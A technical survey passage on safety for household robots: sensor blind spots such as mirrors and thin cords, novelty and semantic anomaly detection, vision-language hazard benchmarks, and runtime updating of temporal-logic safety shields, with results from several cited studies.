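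Mirrors cause similar errors. A mirror seen head-on shows the robot its own reflection at twice the mirror's distance, so a robot with a 0.3-metre margin would stop 0.15 metres from the glass. A mirror seen at an angle may show open floor. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, placed mirrors around a simulated table and tested five AI models that control robot arms. Average success rates fell by 10.8 to 56.7 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell the least, but with two upright mirrors it touched one in 85% of runs. Plain panels of the same shape also caused many failures in the two models tested with them. But runs that failed only with the mirrors outnumbered those that failed only with the panels, by 42 to 3 in the clearest case, so the reflections contributed to the failures as well as the obstruction. These models work from camera images,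 so the results don't show how well a depth-based filter would do, but they suggest that it couldn't rely on the planner to avoid the mirror.

Depth sensing can also miss thin objects. *Combining Optimal Control and Learning for Visual Navigation in Novel Environments* (2019) reported that thin wires, power strips and shiny chair legs were missing or wrong in its robot's depth estimates. Newer sensors are better, but a camera with 640 pixels across a 70-degree view still covers 4.4 millimetres per pixel at two metres. At that distance, a 6-millimetre lamp cord is one or two pixels wide, and noise reduction may remove it.

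Dark fabric can absorb the infrared light that many depth cameras use, and cloth is also hard to detect by touch. A curtain or a cat's tail may push back too weakly to reach the collision threshold. Bumpers and ultrasonic sensors can detect glass, so combining several kinds of sensor makes sense.

### Dangers that have no shape

A spoon and a knife can take up almost the same space, but a knife's tip concentrates force on a much smaller area. A 20-newton push over 1 square centimetre of a spoon's bowl produces a pressure of 20 newtons per square centimetre. The same push through 1 square millimetre of a knife's tip produces 2,000, nearly four times the highest average pressure that the men in the pain-threshold study could bear on any body part. A force limit that is safe for the robot's bare gripper is therefore not safe when the gripper holds a knife.

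A robot can't tell from a mug's shape whether it holds boiling water, particularly if the mug has a lid. A wet floor has the same shape as a dry one, but the robot needs longer to stop on it and a person may slip. Obstacle avoidance also can't prevent actions that are dangerous without a collision. In CORE's tests, the geometric baseline prevented none of the contextually unsafe tasks.

*Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (Lee, Guo and Kavraki, 2026) compares two planners in three simulated kitchen scenes. One planner only avoided collisions. The other also avoided risky places, using scores from 0 to nearly 1 for how bad it would be to hold one object near another in each of six directions. For example, holding a cup of water above a laptop gets a high score. The table shows each path's average risk on a separate scale that people drew up for the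 test.

| Scene | Risk, collision avoidance only | Risk, with object scores | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass carried through fragile objects | 0.654 | 0.014 | 0.96 m → 1.86 m |
| Cup of water carried near a laptop | 0.580 | 0.408 | 0.68 m → 0.91 m |
| Banana carried near a hot stove | 0.275 | 0.014 | 1.45 m → 1.75 m |

Without the scores, the robot carried the water straight over the laptop. The planner also uses geometry, and lowers its risk estimate if a shelf between the cup and the laptop would force the water to take a longer route. Language models can supply the scores, and three of them agreed with people about whether a pair was risky in 27 to 29 of 30 cases. But the scores depend on knowing what both objects are, so they don't help if the detector mistakes the laptop for a tray. In the planning tests, the researchers labelled the objects by hand.

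### Permission to touch

A filter that keeps the robot 0.3 metres from every surface would also keep it from picking up a mug. *Synergizing Efficiency and Reliability for Continuous Mobile Manipulation* (2026) describes this difficulty both in picking objects up and in putting them down. If the planner treats the target object as an obstacle, the robot has few ways to reach it. Once the robot has picked the object up, the planner can treat it as part of the arm, but then putting it down registers as a collision with the table.

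The usual solution is to exempt certain contacts. In a barrier-function filter, h would become the distance to the nearest surface that doesn't belong to a permitted object, minus the margin. The robot then has to know which cells belong to permitted objects, so it needs recognition again. If the robot has permission to pick up a cushion, and the detector mistakes a sleeping cat for the cushion or includes a cat lying on the cushion in its outline, the filter stops treating the cat as an obstacle. Without the permission, the filter would have protected the cat in both cases.

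*SafeManip* shows how much information such permissions can require. Its software works out which objects a task involves. For rules about matters such as contamination, it also uses a catalogue of 262 kinds of object and fixture with 60 properties, such as "fragile" and "microwavable". This is a good way to avoid writing a separate rule for every object, but the robot still has to match each thing it meets to an entry.

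Narrow permissions can limit the damage from a mistake. For example, a robot could be allowed to touch the cushion only with its fingertips, only during the grasp, and with no more than 10 newtons of force. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) points out that a sensible plan can still produce unsafe contact, and that a controller can keep a poor plan physically safe by limiting the interaction. A 10-newton squeeze would probably wake the cat without injuring it. But a stiff drawer may need 40 newtons, so the robot has to choose the limit based on how it classifies the object.

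## Whether novelty detection can flag hazards no rule names

A distance map cannot show smoke, a leaking pipe or the pull of a snagged lamp cord, and the written rules may not cover them either. Novelty detection needs no list of dangers because it flags anything that differs from a model's training or calibration data, but novelty is a poor guide to danger. Language models and vision-language models (VLMs) can assess danger more directly. They catch some hazards that no rule covers, but in household tests they have missed many others and raised many false alarms.

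### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Whether something is unfamiliar and whether it is dangerous are separate questions, and a home contains every combination of answers.

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | the usual mug, empty on its shelf | a lamp whose cord is caught on a glass pitcher |
| Unfamiliar | a new ornament | a camping-gas canister beside the stove |

A perfect novelty detector would flag both items in the bottom row and neither in the top row. The family would get a pointless alarm about the ornament and no warning about the lamp. The detector would flag the canister for being unfamiliar rather than flammable. If it keeps learning from recent images, it will treat the canister as familiar after the canister has sat beside the stove for a week, even though the gas is still just as flammable.

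### Three ways to measure unfamiliarity

The rejection rules for perception networks score one detected object at a time. Scene-level detectors score the whole image, so they can react to things the object detector missed. Most use one of three signals.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. After training on ordinary scenes, it rebuilds similar scenes well and others badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy, called the reconstruction error, suggests something new. AnomNOVIC uses a version of this method to find objects on a table. The error grows with the number of pixels that change and how much they change. A new red rug that fills a quarter of the image could therefore produce a much larger error than a stretch of lamp cord 60 pixels long and two wide, which covers 0.04% of a 640 by 480 image.

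Feature distance compares a summary of the current image with summaries of earlier ones. It is less sensitive to individual pixels, but it still measures resemblance, so a living room with a lamp and a pitcher on the table is close to many other living rooms, regardless of where the lamp's cord runs.

Latent safety filters can also use ensemble disagreement, which measures how much the answers of networks trained for the same task differ. Disagreement tends to be high on images unlike the networks' training data. If the task is to name objects, all the networks will confidently name the lamp and the pitcher, but their agreement doesn't help predict what will happen when the robot picks up the lamp.

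*Beyond Behaviour* (2026) suggests that much of a novelty detector's signal can come from appearance alone. It measured how unusual the internal states of three robot-control models became as videos of hazards progressed towards visible harm. The scores rose as the harm approached, but after the researchers controlled for movement and changes in appearance, the difference from calm scenes shrank to about a third of its original size in the parts of the models that process images and language. The models' most common first response was to move towards the danger.

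### How many alarms would be real

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if dangerous novelties are rare. Suppose it flags 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of all other frames, and one frame in 1,000 contains a dangerous novelty. Then

P(danger | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 2%

In 100,000 frames, the detector would raise 95 real alarms and 4,995 false ones. At one frame a second, that is a false alarm about every 20 seconds. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

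Dangerous novelties may also be rarer in homes than one frame in 1,000. At one frame in 10,000, only about 0.2% of alarms would be real. Consecutive frames look alike, so the alarms would come in bursts and the family would notice fewer separate interruptions, but most of those would probably still be false.

### The lamp and the pitcher

The lamp is a hard case for almost every safeguard, because the robot recognizes both the lamp and the pitcher, and a collision check predicts no contact. An image of the cord running through the pitcher's handle may differ by a few dozen pixels from one of the cord running behind it.

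Tsai and colleagues distinguish two ways the robot can go wrong here. It may not notice that the cord is caught, or it may notice but not predict that the lamp will drag the pitcher. If the robot can't see where the cord runs, they recommend looking from another angle, asking the user or leaving the lamp alone. That is sensible, but the robot first needs a reason to look at the cord. Nothing in the scene looks odd, so a novelty detector won't provide that reason, and the robot has to get it from knowing that cords pull on things.

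The danger also depends on what the robot is about to do. The lamp and pitcher could stand there safely if nobody moved them. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of danger with 1,512 household images, each paired with one safe and one dangerous instruction. In one example, lighting a candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill would place it next to the curtains. A detector that uses only the image has to give the same answer for both instructions, so it gets one of them wrong in every pair.

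VLMs that received the instruction as well as the image didn't do much better. On average, the 13 models in the main comparison got both answers right for 24.1% of pairs, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. The best model, a version of Qwen3-VL, got 38.6% of pairs right. The models tended to approve instructions rather than guess at random, accepting 88% of the safe ones and about 70% of the dangerous ones. Most of the images were AI-generated, but the models showed similar tendencies on 50 real photographs.

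*SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VLMs that plan a robot's actions handle dangerous relations of support, containment and proximity between familiar objects. For example, a robot should take a vase off a stool before moving the stool. In simulated homes with such relations, the seven models finished 52% to 73% of tasks, but only 16% to 40% of tasks safely. In control tasks without such relations, the best model finished 91% safely.

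GPT-5.4 finished 34% of the containment tasks safely but only 3% of the corresponding controls, which contained other hazards, so the relations can't explain every failure. Although the benchmark has no cords, it is the closest measured evidence to the lamp case, and it suggests that recognising the objects and being told to take care are not enough. The standard prompt already included an instruction to consider hazards. Adding specific safety advice helped some models, though it sometimes reduced the number of tasks they finished.

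### Smoke, a leak and a person on the floor

Some dangers are situations rather than objects, and each affects a novelty detector differently. Smoke changes a large part of the image, so the detector will probably react to it, but it may react the same way to steam from a kettle or low sun through a window. Clear water on a tiled floor changes the image very little, so the detector may miss it. A person who has collapsed can look like someone doing yoga. To tell the difference, the robot would have to consider how long the person has been still and whether they answer when spoken to.

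Smoke alarms and water sensors detect the first two much better, but they work because somebody thought of those hazards in advance. The household would still need something else for hazards nobody has thought of.

### Asking a language model

Semantic anomaly detection uses a language model or VLM to judge whether a scene makes sense. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes semantic anomalies as unusual combinations of familiar things that can make a robot fail. Its examples came from Tesla cars that had reacted to traffic lights on the back of a truck and to pictures of stop signs on billboards. The traffic lights were real and the pictured stop signs were realistic, so a check of individual objects would have found nothing wrong.

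In their system, an open-vocabulary detector turned the camera image into a list of items such as "traffic light on a truck" twice a second. A language model then assessed whether each item could cause unsafe behaviour. They compared this with two conventional detectors in simulated drives containing 50 anomalies. One used feature distance, and the other, SCOD, estimated the object detector's uncertainty, much as an ensemble would.

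| Method | Anomalies flagged | False alarms on other frames |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% |
| Feature distance | 48% | 21% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% |

The language model was clearly better at this task, but its scores need careful interpretation. The researchers counted an anomaly as flagged if the model raised an alarm at any point while the anomaly was visible, but they counted false alarms frame by frame. At two frames a second, a 22% rate means a false alarm about every 2.3 seconds. Many of these came from mistakes in the scene descriptions. With perfect descriptions, the model flagged every anomaly and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%.

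The conventional detectors were better at catching the object detector's mistakes. SCOD raised an alarm for 80% of them and the language model for 9%, with similar false-alarm rates. A home robot could therefore use a conventional detector to check its object labels and a language model to check whether the labelled objects together pose a hazard.

Elhafsi and colleagues also tested a robot arm that put blocks into bowls. They added either a harmless object or one that resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head. The language model flagged 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the harmless objects, compared with 51% and 24% for an autoencoder. The autoencoder's lower rate on lookalikes fits the idea that reconstruction error responds to appearance, since a purple spatula looks much like a purple block.

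The language model's alarms didn't predict whether the robot would fail. With a confusing object on the table, the arm failed in 52% of the episodes that the model had flagged and 68% of those it hadn't. Many of the failures had no obvious cause, and some occurred with no extra object on the table. Whether a scene looks confusing to a person may be a poor predictor of whether a neural network will fail in it.

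Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built the distinction between novelty and danger into the software. A fast check first asks whether the scene is unfamiliar. It converts a text description of the scene into an embedding e and compares it with the stored embeddings e₁, …, e_N of earlier, uneventful scenes. The simplest score is

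s(e) = −max_i cos(e_i, e)

so a scene unlike all the earlier ones gets a high score. If the score passes a threshold, a larger language model then decides whether the anomaly is dangerous and which fallback to use. Meanwhile, the robot follows a path that keeps its fallbacks within reach, which usually means slowing down.

In 500 simulated flights, the drone always reached the fallback the model had chosen. A planner that looked for a way out only after the danger was confirmed succeeded 15% of the time. The simulation allowed the language model 1.5 seconds to answer. In timing tests for a real drone, the fast check took about 0.03 seconds, but GPT-4 averaged 18.9 seconds when it reasoned step by step. A home robot moving at half a metre per second would travel more than nine metres in that time, so it would have to stop and wait, though newer models may well be faster.

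The second stage can greatly reduce false alarms. In written scenarios about an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. If these rates held in the earlier example, the share of alarms that are real would rise from 2% to about 14%. But the system would also miss more of the dangerous novelties, about 15% instead of 5%.

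This design misses any danger that the fast check classifies as normal, because the second model never runs. The fast check passes the lamp if the scene description is "a lamp on a table, a glass pitcher on a table", but might flag it if the description includes "a cord around the pitcher's handle". *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) compares image features directly instead of using descriptions, and locates anomalies within the image. That removes one source of omissions, but the method still identifies anomalies by how closely a scene resembles earlier ones.

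### Two benchmarks for the home

Two benchmarks with almost identical names test whether VLMs can recognise household hazards. One tests whether they can warn about a robot's own actions, and the other tests whether they can find hazards already in the room.

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 438 videos of robots doing something dangerous, some from a simulator and some from a video generator. Annotators marked when each action began to lead towards harm, when harm became very likely and when it happened. A model earns the full 100 points for a warning given after the danger starts to develop but early enough to prevent harm, and fewer for a later one. The table shows when the models gave their warnings.

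| System | Too early | At the best time | Later, but before the harm | Never, or after the harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 54% | 22% | 15% | 9% | 28.4 |
| HD-Guard | 25% | 15% | 28% | 32% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 14% | 19% | 29% | 21.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 15% | 9% | 10% | 18.4 |

Every video contains a hazard, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model would raise an alarm during safe housework. A model that always reported danger would detect every hazard, and InternVL3.5-8B detected 97%. The large share of early warnings is the best indication of how common false alarms would be.

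An early warning isn't always a mistake. The annotators differed by an average of 1.1 seconds on when the danger began, before they resolved their disagreements. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) also found that VLMs rarely recognised a situation that was already unsafe, but several set-ups warned before a large share of unsafe events. A robot that needs time to stop benefits more from an early warning than from one that comes when the situation is already unsafe.

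Pu and colleagues designed HD-Guard for speed. A small model checks the video continuously and sends doubtful cases to a larger one. Its average delay was 3.1 seconds, compared with 6.25 for Qwen3-Omni, which also scored lower. But a robot moving at half a metre per second travels about 1.5 metres in 3.1 seconds, so even HD-Guard is too slow to prevent a sudden collision, though it suits dangers that develop gradually.

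Apart from early alarms, the main errors were overlooked objects and poor physical reasoning. When a robot put a sealed plastic container into a microwave, GPT-5.1 identified both objects, described the placement as gentle, and classified the action as safe. HD-Guard detected the risk of an explosion, but only about two seconds after the annotators thought harm had become very likely.

The other benchmark, *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2026), places hazards in simulated rooms and has models search for them by walking and looking around. Each of its 1,000 tasks contains one to five hazards and allows up to 20 steps. The hazards involve fire, electric shock, falling objects, tripping or danger to children. The main measure, F1, combines precision (the share of reports that are correct) with recall (the share of hazards found).

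| Inspector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, on 50 tasks | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Small model trained for the task | 58.3% | 37.1% | 45.3% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 41.4% | 29.9% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4% | 31.2% | 30.8% |

No model without special training found more than 18% of the dangers to children, such as kitchen knives on a TV stand. Poor exploration was part of the problem. GPT-5.5 spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot. When the researchers stopped the models from walking, GPT-5.5's F1 fell by only 2.4 points, compared with 16.1 for the specially trained model.

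The researchers also used GPT-5.5 to check candidate hazards while they built the benchmark. For each candidate, they gave it ten clear views and a hint about the objects and the type of danger. A person reviewed 116 of the hazards it had accepted and found no errors. So the model could judge these hazards well when somebody pointed them out, but it found fewer than a third of them by itself. The benchmark task is also easier than finding unnamed hazards, because models assign each report to one of the five types.

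VLMs can also raise alarms based on which objects are present, regardless of where they are. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) attributes false alarms about machinery striking construction workers to this bias. In a kitchen, a similar bias could trigger an alarm whenever a child and a knife appear in the same image, even if the knife is out of reach.

### Whether a detector needs a notion of harm

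There is a simple argument that no detector can flag every unnamed hazard unless it is built with some notion of harm. Images of ordinary life show how common each kind of scene is, p(o) for an observation o, but not whether it is dangerous, h(o), because the same frequencies are compatible with any assignment of danger. A burning pan and a bunch of flowers could be equally unlike everything in the data. If a detector based only on p(o) raises no alarm about a scene, that scene could still be dangerous, so the only such detector certain to miss nothing is one that always raises an alarm.

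The usual reply is that foundation models, which learn from vast amounts of text and images, already know a lot about harm, so they don't have to learn from a family's kitchen that fire burns people. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, provide good evidence for this. They wrote short scenarios based on American hospital injury reports and asked models which of four injuries was most likely. Three leading models averaged 92.3% accuracy.

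The reply answers the objection about knowledge, but noticing a danger is harder than knowing that something is dangerous. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate on video than on text, and GPT-5 was 40% less accurate. Smaller and faster models, which are easier to run on a robot, generally did worse than large ones. The written question also reveals part of the answer, because it presupposes that an injury is likely.

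A robot that knows what causes harm still can't detect a hazard its sensors don't show. If an unlabelled bottle could hold water or drain cleaner and both look the same, the robot has to treat the contents as unknown or ask. And if a shield treats the lack of a warning from a VLM as proof that a scene is safe, it makes the closed-world assumption again, with the model's knowledge in place of the written vocabulary.

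The evidence therefore supports using these models to add caution, but not to remove it. An alarm could make the robot slow down or look again, which does little harm if the alarm is false. Without an alarm, every existing rule and distance limit would stay in force. (Turning an alarm into a lasting rule is a separate problem.) It makes sense to ask the models about the robot's next action as well as the scene. LEASH, which checks each proposed action, had much more encouraging results with GPT-6 Astra than older models had on these benchmarks, though its tasks were different.

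Tsai and colleagues propose a good test for any such system. A robot is asked to move a lamp near a glass pitcher, in two versions that differ only in the route of the lamp's cord. A robot that always moves the lamp will break the pitcher when the cord is caught, and one that refuses to move any lamp near glass will fail when the cord is free. To pass both versions, the robot has to notice the cord and predict what it will do when the lamp moves.

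## Adding new propositions and rules while the robot is running

An alarm about a cat protects the cat only while the alarm lasts, but a rule about animals would apply every time the robot carries tea down the hallway. Several research systems can add or change a rule within seconds, without retraining. This works best when designers have prepared a template that needs only the name of the new object. Adding a new kind of condition takes much more work, and in either case the robot may already be breaking the rule when it is added. Systems that write their own rules have prevented a lot of dangerous behaviour in tests, but none can guarantee that its rules are the right ones.

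### From a cat to a rule about animals

Suppose the robot's vocabulary covers people but not animals, and it meets a cat while carrying tea. Protecting the cat takes five steps:

1. Name it. The owner, a detector or a VLM supplies the word "cat".
2. Ground the name in sensor data. Software defines a new proposition, `near_animal`, which is true when the detector finds a cat and the depth reading places it within a metre.
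3. Attach the proposition to a rule. The hot-drink rule becomes `G(holding_hot → ¬(near_person ∨ near_animal))`.
4. Rebuild the automaton and the shield. The model of the home now has to include the ways a cat can move, and the algorithm solves the game again.
5. Resume, after checking that the robot's current state is in the new winning region.

The automaton hardly changes. It still has two states, but three of the eight possible labels now lead to "broken", up from one of four. Most of the work is in the second and fourth steps, because the detector has to find cats reliably and the model has to allow for whatever a cat might do.

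Designers can do in advance much of the work of adding a rule by writing a template such as "keep hot drinks a metre away from ___". The lamp cord caught on the glass pitcher is an example of what happens without a template.

| Step | Cat, with a template | Caught cord, without a template |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "cat" | a relation between a lamp, its cord and a pitcher |
| Ground | an outline and a depth reading | the cord's path through the handle |
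| Attach | fill in the blank | write a new rule about lifting lamps |
| Rebuild | combine shields computed earlier | model how cords pull on things, then solve a new game |
| Resume | check the distance to the cat | check whether the robot is already lifting the lamp |

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) worked out the mathematics for the template case in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*. Their robot discovers stationary obstacles while exploring an unfamiliar place. The designers list every possible requirement in advance, but the robot learns which ones apply only through its sensors. Ten possible requirements have 1,024 combinations, too many to prepare a shield for each, so the method computes one shield per requirement and combines the relevant ones at runtime.

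The software combines the shields by keeping only the actions that all the relevant ones allow. This can leave the robot with no allowed action, for example if the shield for one obstacle allows only a step to the left and the shield for another allows only a step to the right. The software removes such dead ends by the same repeated elimination that finds a winning region. Corsi and colleagues prove that the result allows exactly the same actions as a shield computed from scratch. Preparation took a few minutes. Each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, while recomputing the shield took up to five times as long.

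The shields in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* also adapt at runtime, but only by improving their estimates of unknown quantities. The safety condition stays the same. Such a shield could learn how slippery the kitchen floor is, but it could not add a rule to protect cats.

### A larger alphabet

In automata theory, each possible label is a "letter" and the set of all labels is the "alphabet". Every new proposition doubles the alphabet, because it can be true or false alongside each existing label. Ten propositions give 1,024 letters and 11 give 2,048. A program that listed a transition for every letter would soon run out of memory.

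Symbolic methods avoid the list. Corsi and colleagues use binary decision diagrams, which store a condition as a network of yes-or-no questions and merge the parts that repeat. The new hot-drink rule needs three questions: whether the robot is holding a hot drink, whether a person is near and whether an animal is near. Having 50 other propositions in the vocabulary wouldn't add any questions, because the diagram skips propositions that don't affect the answer. Some conditions still produce very large diagrams, but simple household rules rarely should.

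The model of the home is a bigger problem. If a hallway has 100 cells, the robot's position has 100 possible values. A cat that can be in any cell, or absent, multiplies this by 101 to give 10,100 states. A second cat raises the total to about a million. Engineers can reduce the number of states by using larger cells or tracking only the nearest animal, but this makes the shield more cautious.

### A proposition without a past

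The hot-drink rule concerns only the present, so it can start work as soon as `near_animal` has a value. Rules about earlier events are harder. Suppose a family wants the robot to serve food only if the cat has never been on the counter with it:

`G(serving → H ¬cat_on_counter)`

The operator H, for "historically", means "at every moment until now". A rule that uses H might allow the robot to serve a plate only if `cat_on_counter` has been false at every moment until now. If the family adds `cat_on_counter` at three o'clock, the robot has no earlier values for it. The closed-world assumption treats those missing values as false, so the rule allows the robot to serve a plate that the cat licked at two.

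A rule that requires an earlier event has the opposite problem. If the robot may serve a plate only after someone has washed it, and the record of washing starts at three o'clock, the robot will refuse to serve a plate that someone washed at two. The refusal wastes time but harms nobody. Designers can therefore make many history rules safer by requiring evidence of a safe event instead of the absence of a dangerous one.

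If the robot has kept its camera images, it could also run the new detector on them to fill in the earlier values. That raises privacy concerns, and the images won't show what happened while the robot was in another room. Otherwise, the shield can mark the earlier values as unknown and stop the robot from serving anything that was already on the counter.

### When the robot is already too close

Suppose the update arrives when the robot is standing 0.6 metres from the cat with a mug of tea. The robot's state was safe under the old rule, but under the new one its label is {holding_hot, near_animal}, and the automaton moves to "broken" on its first step. The robot is already outside the new winning region, so the shield can't choose an action that keeps it inside. Blocking every action would leave the mug beside the cat.

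A better approach is to move the robot to a state where it can obey the new rule before enforcing that rule. The old shield stays active to protect people while a recovery routine backs the robot away. At 0.2 metres per second, the robot would cover the missing 0.4 metres in two seconds. The new shield takes over once the robot enters that shield's winning region.

But the winning region may be much smaller than "everywhere more than a metre from the cat". As with the toddler who walks up to a waiting robot, no open floor is safe if the model lets the cat catch up. The family would have added a rule that the robot can't obey with the cat in the room. One solution is to restrict only the robot's own movement:

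`G((holding_hot ∧ near_animal) → X ¬approaching)`

Here ∧ means "and", and X means "at the next moment". The robot can satisfy this version from 0.6 metres away by standing still or backing off. This version offers less protection, because the robot may keep holding the tea over a cat that has walked up to it.

Corsi and colleagues call the general problem "safe handover". In their solution, each shield treats all the space the robot can't observe as unsafe, so the robot never enters a place where an undiscovered obstacle might be. The robot keeps the old shield until it finds a new one that covers its current position. They prove that this method is safe and always leaves the robot an action. However, the proof is for stationary obstacles, and the method wouldn't have protected the cat in the hallway, which was in full view, in space that the old vocabulary classed as harmless. To get the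 same protection there, the robot would also need a default-deny policy.

### CORE's rules from camera images

CORE uses a VLM to propose rules from camera images. Ravichandran and colleagues give the system only general guidance, such as to follow pedestrian social norms. The VLM writes each rule as an operator applied to a class of object. For example, `AROUND(wet_floor_sign)` marks the sign and the area surrounding it. `NEAR` marks a solid object the robot could hit, `BETWEEN` marks the gaps between objects such as traffic cones, and `ON` marks a surface such as a floor or lawn. The VLM first explains its reasoning, then lists the regions it considers safe and unsafe.

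SAM 3 then outlines each named class in the image. The software expands the outline for `AROUND`, fills the gaps for `BETWEEN`, and subtracts all the unsafe regions from the safe ones. It then uses depth readings to project the result onto a floor map with 20-centimetre cells. Each cell stores how many observations marked it safe and how many marked it unsafe, and counts as safe if at least half marked it safe. The barrier function is the distance to the edge of the safe area, and it adjusts the robot's commands as it would in a geometric safety layer.

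The researchers tested CORE on 12 simulated tasks in a warehouse, a hospital and an outdoor residential area, running each task five times. In half the tasks, the planner tried to do something inappropriate, such as driving past a wet-floor sign or close to a working forklift, and CORE succeeded if it prevented this. The other tasks had harmless routes, which CORE had to let the robot complete.

| Source of the rules | All 60 runs | Harmless tasks | Unsafe tasks |
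|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 98.3% | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE | 95.0% | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Rules a language model wrote beforehand | 55.0% | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Geometry alone | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |

The third row is the most informative comparison because its language model had the same instructions as CORE's VLM but no images. It wrote generic rules that worked only for obvious hazards. This is strong evidence for writing rules on the spot, although the researchers chose tasks in which avoiding obstacles wasn't enough.

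On a real four-legged robot in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in 86.6% of 30 trials. It prevented the unsafe behaviour in 13 of 15 trials, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 98% for the true rate.

CORE also fills in templates, in the sense that it can name any class of object but has only four operators. It could generate `AROUND(cat)` the first time the robot encountered a cat, but not a rule about a cord caught on a handle or about carrying tea, because its rules cover where the robot may go and not what it is doing.

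CORE's processing speed is also a serious limitation indoors. The VLM takes 4.1 seconds to process an image, during which a robot at CORE's top speed of 0.35 metres per second travels about 1.4 metres. The system discards measurements within three metres of the robot because close objects block the view and lead the VLM to wrong conclusions. It would therefore not create a rule for a cat that came out from under a sofa one metre ahead.

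Ravichandran and colleagues avoid the problem of a robot that is already too close by assuming that no update ever marks the robot's current position as unsafe. Their guarantee therefore holds only if the robot detects every danger before entering it. They calculate that at least 90% of journeys will be safe if each look has a 75% chance of detecting a danger and the robot gets three looks during a four-metre approach.

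That calculation allows about three seconds per look. At 4.1 seconds, only two results would arrive in time, and the chance that every look misses the danger would rise from about 1.6% to 6.3%. Both figures assume that the looks are independent, which they may well not be. In one hospital run, the VLM listed a bin and a table but missed a clearly visible wet-floor sign. The researchers acknowledge that if the VLM failed completely in a quarter of settings, the guarantee would fall to 75%.

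### Repairing a specification

Sometimes the vocabulary is adequate but an assumption about the home turns out to be false. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) built a system that rewrites the specification when this happens. GR(1) ("generalized reactivity of rank 1") is a restricted form of temporal logic whose specifications state that the system will meet certain guarantees if certain assumptions about the environment hold. Software can build controllers from GR(1) specifications much faster than from unrestricted LTL.

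Their simplest example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The designers assumed that the two never occur together. When they do, the system pauses, removes the false assumption, and checks whether the pump can still meet both guarantees. It can't, so the system weakens the first one, and the pump no longer has to run when the water is high if there is methane. The system then builds a new shield.

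In tests where both conditions could occur together, the repaired shield met the revised guarantees in every run. A fixed shield that enforced both original guarantees where possible never met the revised ones. Another test used Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. During the test, the oxygen began to run out twice as fast as the designers had assumed. Fixed shields failed almost every time, whereas the adaptive one never let the oxygen reach zero. It did this partly by giving up two of the rescue goals, and it recorded that change in a readable log.

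The robot's current state is provably always in the new winning region, because the method weakens guarantees until it is. Adding `near_animal` makes a guarantee stricter, so the proof doesn't apply to the robot beside the cat. The method also uses a fixed set of variables, so it could detect that the cat sometimes enters the kitchen, contrary to an assumption, only if the specification already had a variable for the cat.

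### Safety checks as code

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a system that writes new checks before every action. A VLM examines the scene, retrieves three similar cases from long-term memory, and writes the checks as short executable conditions. Before the robot turns on a microwave, for example, a condition might check whether there is a fork inside. If any condition detects a danger, the system blocks the action.

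Other checks concern the order of events. At the start of a task, the VLM lists requirements such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on. The system compares these with its record of recent actions and inserts any missing step. It can apply a newly written requirement to earlier actions in the same task because it stores the actions rather than only the labels that older rules needed.

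In simulated homes, the system reduced the share of dangerous instructions that three AI agents carried out from 84.1% to 4.8%. It blocked 89.9% of them for the right reason. The agents completed 89.0% of harmless tasks, compared with 96.2% without the system. The strongest alternative allowed 7.6% of the dangerous instructions but let the agents finish only 24.1% of the harmless tasks, so the new system's advantage is mostly that it interferes less. The system did much worse on long tasks with hidden timing hazards, where the agents made safe plans 36.7% of the time, compared with 10% without it.

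The system stores new checks in its long-term memory if they run without errors, and nobody has to approve them. But code that runs without errors can still test the wrong thing. For example, a check for forks in the microwave would miss a metal spoon. The mistake could spread to later cases, because the VLM retrieves stored cases as examples.

### Filters that take a picture or a phrase

Learned filters can change what they avoid without any written propositions. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply a picture of a situation the robot should prevent. Its latent safety filter predicts how closely the robot's future states could resemble the picture, and takes over if the resemblance would become too strong. The filter is trained with randomly chosen images from the robot's own data as the forbidden situation, so once trained, it accepts a new picture immediately.

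In a simulated driving task, the filter kept the car safe in 92.4% of runs that started from a state where safety was possible, compared with 90.8% for an ordinary filter trained for a single forbidden area. The difference is too small to matter, which suggests that the flexibility does little to reduce safety. The filter also worked on a real arm that swept chocolates across a table, where it kept the chocolates out of areas that users had marked with a picture.

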